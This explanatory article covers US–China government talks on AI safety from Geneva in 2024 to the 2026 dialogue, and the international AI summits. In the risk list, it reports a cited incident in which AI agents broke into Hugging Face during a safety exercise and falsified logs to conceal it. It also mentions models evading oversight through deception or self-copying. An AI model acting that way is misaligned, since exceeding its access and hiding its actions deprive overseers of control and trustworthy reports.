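# Government talks on AI safety, and why the second Trump administration was slow to hold them

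## What formal AI safety talks are, and how long there were none

Since 2023 governments have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in meetings between the United States and China, at international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, and at the United Nations. The US–China meetings get most of the attention because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems and each government sees the other as its main rival in the technology. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. They did not do so again until 20 September 2026, twenty months into Donald Trump's second term. Analysts disagree about why it took so long. They also disagree about whether talks had taken place by a given date, mostly because they define "talks" differently.

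### What counts as talks

Formal talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between officials who speak for their governments under a mandate that both sides acknowledge. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot commit their governments. Hass and Edelman (2026), in *From Geneva*, a podcast of the Brookings Institution in Washington, drew on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. If those years are counted back from mid-2026, they cover the whole period when officials were not meeting. So a report in 2025 that Americans and Chinese were talking about AI safety could have been true of scholars but not of the two governments.

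Some events fall between Track 1 and Track 2. On 12 November 2026 Beijing hosted a "U.S.-China Political Dialogue", at which a senior Communist Party official spoke. *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed Chinese government departments among the participants, but on the American side only political parties and the strategic and business community. Xinhua also reported nothing about AI. Despite its name, the event does not belong in a count of formal AI talks.

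Contacts between governments also differ in how far they commit anyone, and a mention of AI by leaders commits them least. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and AI came up each time. After the May meeting, a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about guardrails. He replied, "We talked about it", and added that rivals find guardrails hard to agree on, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs. After the November meeting, Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Such remarks give officials nothing definite to carry out. But leaders can settle a point of substance without talks between officials. In Lima in November 2024,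 according to Geopolitechs, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

An agreement to talk is a promise that officials will meet, and the meeting can come months later. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 (AccessWDUN, 2024). Both leaders affirmed there that their experts needed to meet, wrote Watson (2024), the spokesperson of Biden's National Security Council, and the experts met in Geneva six months later. Trump and Xi made a similar agreement in Beijing in May 2026, which the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within "four to eight weeks" (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), but they took about four months to begin.

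Most people who ask whether talks happened mean a meeting of officials. Geneva was one, and New York, on 20 September 2026, was a less clear-cut one, because China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes trade consultations between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

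At the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China agreed on two standing mechanisms, which are meant to outlast any one meeting. One is a recurring dialogue, which the White House named the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The other is a channel through which each government would tell the other about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements of both. The White House set no start date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

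Much of the argument over the record comes from confusing these levels. On 25 September 2026, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, which included the new dialogue. One can still argue that a commitment to exchange views is not an agreement about AI itself.

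The word "first" can also mislead. China's Commerce Ministry described the New York talks as the "first dialogue" on AI, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) makes clear that it meant the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks came more than two years earlier. Days after the New York talks, the White House scheduled the "next exchange" for November, which implies that one had already taken place. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* nevertheless described the November round as "inaugural".

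### What the governments talk about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. China and the United States both signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 (The Diplomat, 2024), but the two governments have no agreed definition of the term. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting of the Trump years to work on one, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Mythos did more than any other model to bring the subject back in 2026. The US company Anthropic withheld it from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

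Four kinds of risk recur in what officials and their advisers say:

- Misuse by non-state actors, meaning criminals or terrorists who use a capable model to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Bessent gave this as the purpose of the planned talks in May 2026, as The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported.
- Cyberattack more broadly, including by states and by accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered the case of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.
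- Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. By autumn 2026 Bessent had added uncontrollable agents to his list of topics.
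- Military use, above all anything that touches nuclear weapons. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose views aisafetychina summarises, also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

Several other matters come up in the same conversations, including chip export controls, the US rules that limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power on such chips in data centres abroad. The US government does not regard the controls as a topic for safety talks, but Chinese officials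 raised them in Geneva.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It is a common technique, and developers can use it on their own models. US officials accuse Chinese firms of using it on American models without permission, so the dispute is about theft as well as safety.

Model evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does this for the US government. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quoted Bessent as saying in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for model evaluation. This is a more modest aim than global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight set by international bodies. The Trump administration says it rejects global governance.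 In autumn 2025, Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported this rejection alongside Xi's proposal for a world AI organisation that would set such rules.

### Why one government's account is not enough

Most of these meetings are private, and the main evidence for them is the readout, a government's own published account. The two sides' readouts often differ. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit listed 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but did not mention AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments. Bessent and Trump broadly confirmed the Chinese account in television interviews.

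The September texts are much closer to each other, but the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", and it puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. Trump also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither accepts nor rejects the term. Points that appear in both readouts are reasonably safe to rely on, but anything in only one is that government's version until another source confirms it.

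### The dates

| Date | Event | Kind of contact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration | Multilateral declaration | The Diplomat |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, at Woodside, affirm that their experts should meet | Agreement to talk | AccessWDUN; Watson |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese delegations discuss AI risk in Geneva | Meeting of officials | Watson |
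| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over nuclear weapons decisions | Leaders' statement | Geopolitechs |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump begins a second term | Change of government | – |
| Autumn 2025 | Trump and Xi, in South Korea, ease trade and technology controls for a year | Leaders' meeting on trade | Dawn |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing | Leaders' mention | aisafetychina |
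| 19 May 2026 | China announces that the two leaders agreed on an AI dialogue | Agreement to talk | Xinhua |
| 20 September 2026 | He Lifeng's and Bessent's teams discuss AI in New York | Meeting of officials | China Daily |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington, agree on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel | Standing mechanisms, agreed | ChinaTechNews |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department tightens chip export controls | US measure | The Straits Times |
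| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, agree on guardrails, by Trump's account | Leaders' mention | Frudd |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Planned leaders' meeting | The Straits Times |

The Geneva and New York talks were 28 months apart. Biden was president for the first eight of those months, so the second Trump administration was not solely responsible for the gap. The New York talks came 20 months after Trump's inauguration, and for the first 16 of those months the two leaders had not even agreed to hold a dialogue.

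Both figures count the New York talks as formal because the officials there had an acknowledged mandate, which formal talks require. They also considered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. However, these were economic officials discussing AI as one item in the eighth round of a trade negotiation, whereas the Geneva meeting was only about AI. If only a separate meeting on AI counts, the gap is more than 30 months and still running, since neither government appears to have announced that the November round of talks between officials took place.

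Trump's second term is often described as one without formal US–China talks on AI safety. This was true until 20 September 2026, so earlier articles that say it were correct when published but are now out of date.

### Four explanations for the gap

Participants and analysts have offered four main explanations for the delay, and more than one may be true. The first is that the Trump administration did not want the talks, because it believed the United States was winning an AI race and that safety negotiations would slow the country down. The second is that Washington doubted talks with Beijing were worth holding, because China might concede little or honour little of what it agreed to. The third, from Chinese officials and scholars, is that American conduct was to blame, above all chip export controls and what they regard as a refusal to deal on equal terms. The fourth is that the US government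 had too few agencies and staff able to prepare and continue such talks.

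## US–China talks under Biden: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The only formal US–China talks on AI under Biden, held in Geneva, went badly. American analysts still disagree about who was to blame, and many of them draw on the meeting when judging whether further talks are worthwhile.

### How AI reached the leaders' agenda

Washington proposed the talks. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he and his colleagues pushed hard to get the two presidents to discuss AI safety, and that Beijing at first gave them what he calls a cold shoulder. Chinese officials thought the Americans were raising the subject during a heated competition over AI, and they resented the export controls the same administration was imposing on them.

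Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised the matter with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. Beijing eventually agreed, though Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans persuaded the Chinese or merely wore them down. He thinks Chinese leaders noticed that other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead on AI, and concluded that having the topic on the agenda would do them little harm.

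If Gewirtz is right that Beijing had little to lose by agreeing to talks, it may have agreed without wanting anything from them, or at least nothing the Americans had in mind. But he is describing Chinese motives from the American side. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), by contrast, reports that Xi and Wang appeared serious at the Woodside summit in November 2023 about setting up an AI channel for emergencies.

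The public result at Woodside was one sentence. The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The sentence set no date or agenda for the talks and named no participants. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

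The same White House text also recorded Biden's insistence that advanced American technology not be used against American security, which is the stated reason for the chip export controls. The two governments therefore left Woodside with a plan to discuss AI risk and an unresolved dispute over chips. The American wording tied the talks to risk and safety but left open whether China could raise the chip dispute in them.

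### The Geneva meeting

Shortly before the delegations met, a senior White House official told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The official expected no deliverables, only an exchange of views on technical risks that would shape later rounds. But Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported the day before the meeting.

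On 14 May 2024, roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). The leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

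The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no decisions, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Each published its own account. The table compares the White House readout with the Chinese foreign ministry's, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies present | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and industry; the National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); the Cyberspace Administration (internet regulation); the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
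| Main message | AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to benefit from it | AI should put people first, and the United Nations should lead in governing it |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| Further contact | Lines of communication on AI risk should stay open | Both sides will keep working to carry out what the leaders agreed at their California summit |

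Neither government mentioned the other's complaint. The two texts overlap on only a few points. Each side explained how it sees AI risk and what it does about it, and both saw benefits as well as dangers and favoured staying in touch.

The White House did not explain what "misuse" it meant (Keaten and Chan 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). In a commentary soon after the meeting, Geopolitechs guessed that the White House meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the Biden team needed to be seen raising these issues in an election year. China's complaint was probably mainly about chips. The word translated as "pressure" in that complaint, *daya*, is often rendered as "suppression", so the original is somewhat harsher than the English.

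The delegations also differed about who should write the rules. China wanted a global framework and standards, with the United Nations in the lead. The Americans spoke of building "global consensus" and, Geopolitechs noted, seemed to avoid words like "rules" and "standards". According to China-US Focus, the Chinese officials sought to reverse the technology controls and proposed joint AI research and development projects. The United States was unlikely to agree to either, since joint development could give China the technology that the controls were meant to withhold.

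### Why the two sides talked past each other

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Center gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found his counterparts professional and courteous, but he believes they chose not to take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage.

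Many analysts trace the problem to the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the same mismatch and recommend that each country send senior officials and technical experts next time. Singer adds that a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024.

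The lists of agencies complicate this picture, because China also sent its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, and both heads of the American delegation came from national security and diplomatic posts. Neither readout names anyone below the leaders, so it is hard to check how technical either team was. China's choice of Yang Tao as leader is better evidence. The foreign ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance, and Geopolitechs took the fact that it did not lead as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, much as it sees climate talks.

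American officials disagree about why their Chinese counterparts showed so little interest in extreme risks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. If they did not expect such systems, a warning about losing control of them would have sounded abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were so detached, noting that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

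Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution puts more of the blame on poor preparation. He told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic" and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. Center's account gives this some support, since he told WVIA that the delegations had met to try to frame an agenda. China-US Focus mentions months of preparation, but this evidently did not produce a shared list of topics.

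If Hass is right, better preparation could have produced a better meeting, but if Center is right, it would have helped only a little, because the Chinese delegation had come for something else. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials who hoped to talk about chips would have found that easier without an agreed agenda.

Most of this evidence is American. Center, Remler and Sullivan all served in the administration that imposed the controls, and they have some reason to blame Beijing for the failure. The four attendees cited by the newspaper are anonymous, but the disappointment they describe is the US delegation's. The available sources for the Chinese view are the foreign ministry's readout, state media and scholars. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and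 that American "hegemony" was undermining it.

The commentary in Geopolitechs gives a fuller explanation, based on the author's discussions with experts inside and outside China. Most Chinese experts cared about their country's right to develop AI, and so about how far American controls and sanctions would reach. Some also believed China was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and carry out safety evaluations. The United States had no comparable federal law and relied on voluntary promises by companies and an executive order that might not outlast the election. The author concluded that Chinese officials and firms had little confidence in Washington's will or ability to regulate AI.

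This suggests that the Chinese delegation may have been unenthusiastic for a reason unrelated to bargaining over chips. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks from the most advanced models, but their government had few means of controlling the companies that built them.

Tsinghua University's Sun Chenghao views Geneva more favourably, calling it a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item between the two governments (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither side's readout lists those areas.

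### A second round, agreed but not held

In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington was interested in continuing the dialogue after Geneva, according to China-US Focus. One possible subject was how each country makes frontier models act in line with human values.

Sullivan then met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, three months after the Geneva talks. They agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release gave no date for the second round and mentioned it in the same sentence as a video call between military commanders. The two sides agreed to this even though the dispute over chips was unresolved and Wang used the talks to tell the United States to stop suppressing China's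 economy and technology.

The second round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. Timing was probably a large part of the reason. Officials had needed six months to get from Woodside to Geneva, and six months from late August would have ended after the inauguration. With a presidential election in November, Beijing also had little reason to put effort into a dialogue with officials who might soon be gone. This explanation is an inference from the dates, as neither government appears to have given one publicly.

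Other things may have contributed. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the general state of US–China relations. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed over unrelated issues.

After January 2025, it was up to the Trump administration whether to continue the talks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue them, but that they did not seem particularly interested. The US government also later lost the offices that had run the Geneva meeting.

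### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

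Sullivan told reporters that day that the United States and China had never made such a statement together (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In his 2026 article, Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Agreeing to it with Washington would distance China somewhat from Moscow.

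China had also stayed out of wider efforts of this kind. China-US Focus noted that China had declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments supported. At the Lima briefing, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a text on AI and nuclear launches from a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for China and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

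What they agreed to is narrow. The sentence covers one act, the decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaves out most of the systems around it:

- Early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and software that detect an attack.
- Targeting, or the choice of what a weapon would hit.
- Command and communications, through which leaders receive information and send orders.

If an AI system misread sensor data and reported incoming missiles, a president could order a strike in response and still meet the Lima statement's requirement that a human make the decision.

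American policy already went further than what the two leaders agreed in Lima. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), the Biden administration reaffirmed in October 2024 that a human should stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Los Angeles Times later overstated the Lima agreement by describing it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic, partly because AI may have benefits there. He proposes that the two countries examine the risks at each step from deployment to decision and settle on red lines that both can accept.

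The leaders also did not define "human control" or provide a way to verify it. Verification would be difficult. Sullivan acknowledges that inspectors can detect missiles and warheads but would struggle to count algorithms or work out everything a given algorithm can do.

Sullivan called the result an agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander think that word is too strong. In their view, each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did. They think the diplomats negotiated only when and where the leaders would say so, and they consider this a good model for future talks because neither side has to give anything up.

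The available evidence suggests that the statement was valuable mainly as a precedent. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent danger of anyone giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and he hoped that later administrations would build on this first step.

The Lima meeting is also relevant to the claim that Beijing discusses AI safety only to get chips. Sullivan said that Xi raised the export controls there and Biden defended them again. China still accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, though this may have been easy because it did not require either country to change what it was doing. Beijing was therefore willing to make a small commitment without relief on chips, but the meeting does not show whether it would make one that required it to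 change its behavior. Trump and Xi took up human control over military decisions two years later, in November 2026.

### Unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials began discussing these subjects long before Geneva. The longest-running of the talks described here is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It started in October 2019 and had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. The participants have also produced three reports on AI terminology, which are useful because officials from the two countries can mean different things by the same word.

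In the same week as the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that such meetings allow candid discussions that governments might not be able to have. China-US Focus reports that participants in past exchanges of this kind also reviewed case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI.

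The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a separate series of meetings, mostly among scientists and not limited to the two countries. Leading participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The scientists signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit any government.

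David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used to work in government and takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Hass that its purpose is to do work officials rarely have time for, such as a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one question. He said outsiders can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while both governments remain free to disown the results. Hass added that several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a good deal.

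It is harder to say what the unofficial talks have contributed to official positions. Participants discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, according to Xiao and colleagues. US officials put some of the same subjects on their list for talks in 2026, but they could have found them elsewhere, particularly after Mythos. Sullivan praises unofficial talks in his 2026 article but does not say that the Lima sentence came from them. The clearest output is the shared vocabulary, though it is uncertain how much either government uses it.

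The unofficial talks gave some warning of what would happen in Geneva. The Geopolitechs commentary gives a first-hand account of several discussions of AI governance in the months before the meeting. American experts kept asking whether China took the extreme dangers of advanced models seriously, above all their possible use in making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while most of the Chinese experts wanted to talk about export controls and their country's right to develop. Officials on both sides could have learned from this to settle the agenda first, but there is little sign that they did. Sullivan wants the unofficial talks to continue but does not think they can replace direct contact between governments.

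## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

One week after the Geneva talks, ministers from nearly thirty countries met in Seoul to discuss some of the same dangers. The meeting was the second in a series of government summits on AI that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Over the 27 months after Bletchley, the focus of the summits shifted from preventing catastrophes to spreading the economic benefits of AI. The United States and China signed the same summit text only twice, at the beginning and end of that period.

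| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Britain | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | 27 countries and the EU |
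| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused | About 60 countries and regional blocs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

### Bletchley Park

The governments at Bletchley Park mainly agreed on a description of the problem. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The harm could come from people deliberately misusing a model, or from developers failing to align a model with human intent. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

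The Bletchley Declaration described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems that could do similar harm. What this covers changes as the technology improves, and the description sets no measurable threshold. That may be why Washington and Beijing could both accept it in 2023 and still need to work out a definition in 2026.

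The signatories promised little action. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. No government had to test a model or report an incident.

On the second day, a smaller group began more practical work. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing. China was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later, and most of them joined the network of safety institutes that followed. Cooperation on testing therefore started among the United States and its partners more than a year before Trump returned to office.

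### Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on cooperation in safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian government reprinted all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers were more specific than the leaders at Bletchley Park had been, and gave two examples of a "severe" risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and scientists on the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

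China attended the ministers' session but did not join their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). A week earlier in Geneva, Chinese officials had insisted that the United Nations should lead in governing AI. That position may partly explain why China did not join, since a small group of American partners largely ran the Seoul process.

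The Chinese company Zhipu was one of 16 firms that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. In extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds, The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

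These commitments were probably the most concrete product of the four summits, because an outsider can check whether a company has published its framework. Their weakness is that the companies set the thresholds themselves, although the UK government announced at the time that they had agreed to take input from governments and safety institutes. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. Many signatories had by then done what they promised, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

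### Paris

France called its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and by "action" it largely meant adopting AI. Britain had limited the Bletchley Park summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI, according to CSIS. None of the companies that had written safety frameworks presented them at the event, and they showed new products instead.

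The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) prioritizes access, jobs, open competition and the environment. One paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments from Seoul, so CSIS's finding that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is a slight exaggeration. But the signatories added no new commitments on frontier models, and the statement omits the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

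China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The British government told reporters that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The US government gave no official reason, but CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

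The Paris signatures were a poor guide to countries' positions on AI safety. The text contained little about dangerous models, and China signed it, while Britain, which had started the summit series because of those dangers, did not. Some of the strongest supporters of safety measures also opposed the text. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

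Scientists produced the main safety document of that month, the first International AI Safety Report, which appeared a week before the summit. Yoshua Bengio coordinated it, and more than a hundred people helped assess what advanced AI could do and what risks it posed. Ministers in Seoul had welcomed an interim version and asked for the final one in time for Paris.

The report seems to have had some lasting influence. In July 2026 the Brookings Institution gathered experts to discuss that summer's international meetings. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants thought that different forums were converging on a common set of risks, partly because of the report and a later one from a UN panel. This is the impression of one invited group, but it fits with how similar the topics on official agendas now are.

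### New Delhi and the road to Geneva

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to stop. India still hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and its declaration drew far more support than any earlier one. *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reported endorsements from 89 countries and the EU a few days after the summit closed. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran.

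Most of the New Delhi Declaration is about skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and cheaper access to AI, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The section closest to safety is the one on "secure and trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and advice that anyone can use. The Commons is the summit's most relevant product for safety, and both it and the accompanying guidance are voluntary.

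The Trump administration could easily sign such a text. In the same week, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI and welcomed the event's name change from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", Mint reported. By signing, three months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue, the administration showed that it would join a declaration China had also endorsed, at least if it imposed no obligations.

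China's endorsement is also weak evidence of cooperation at the summit itself. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

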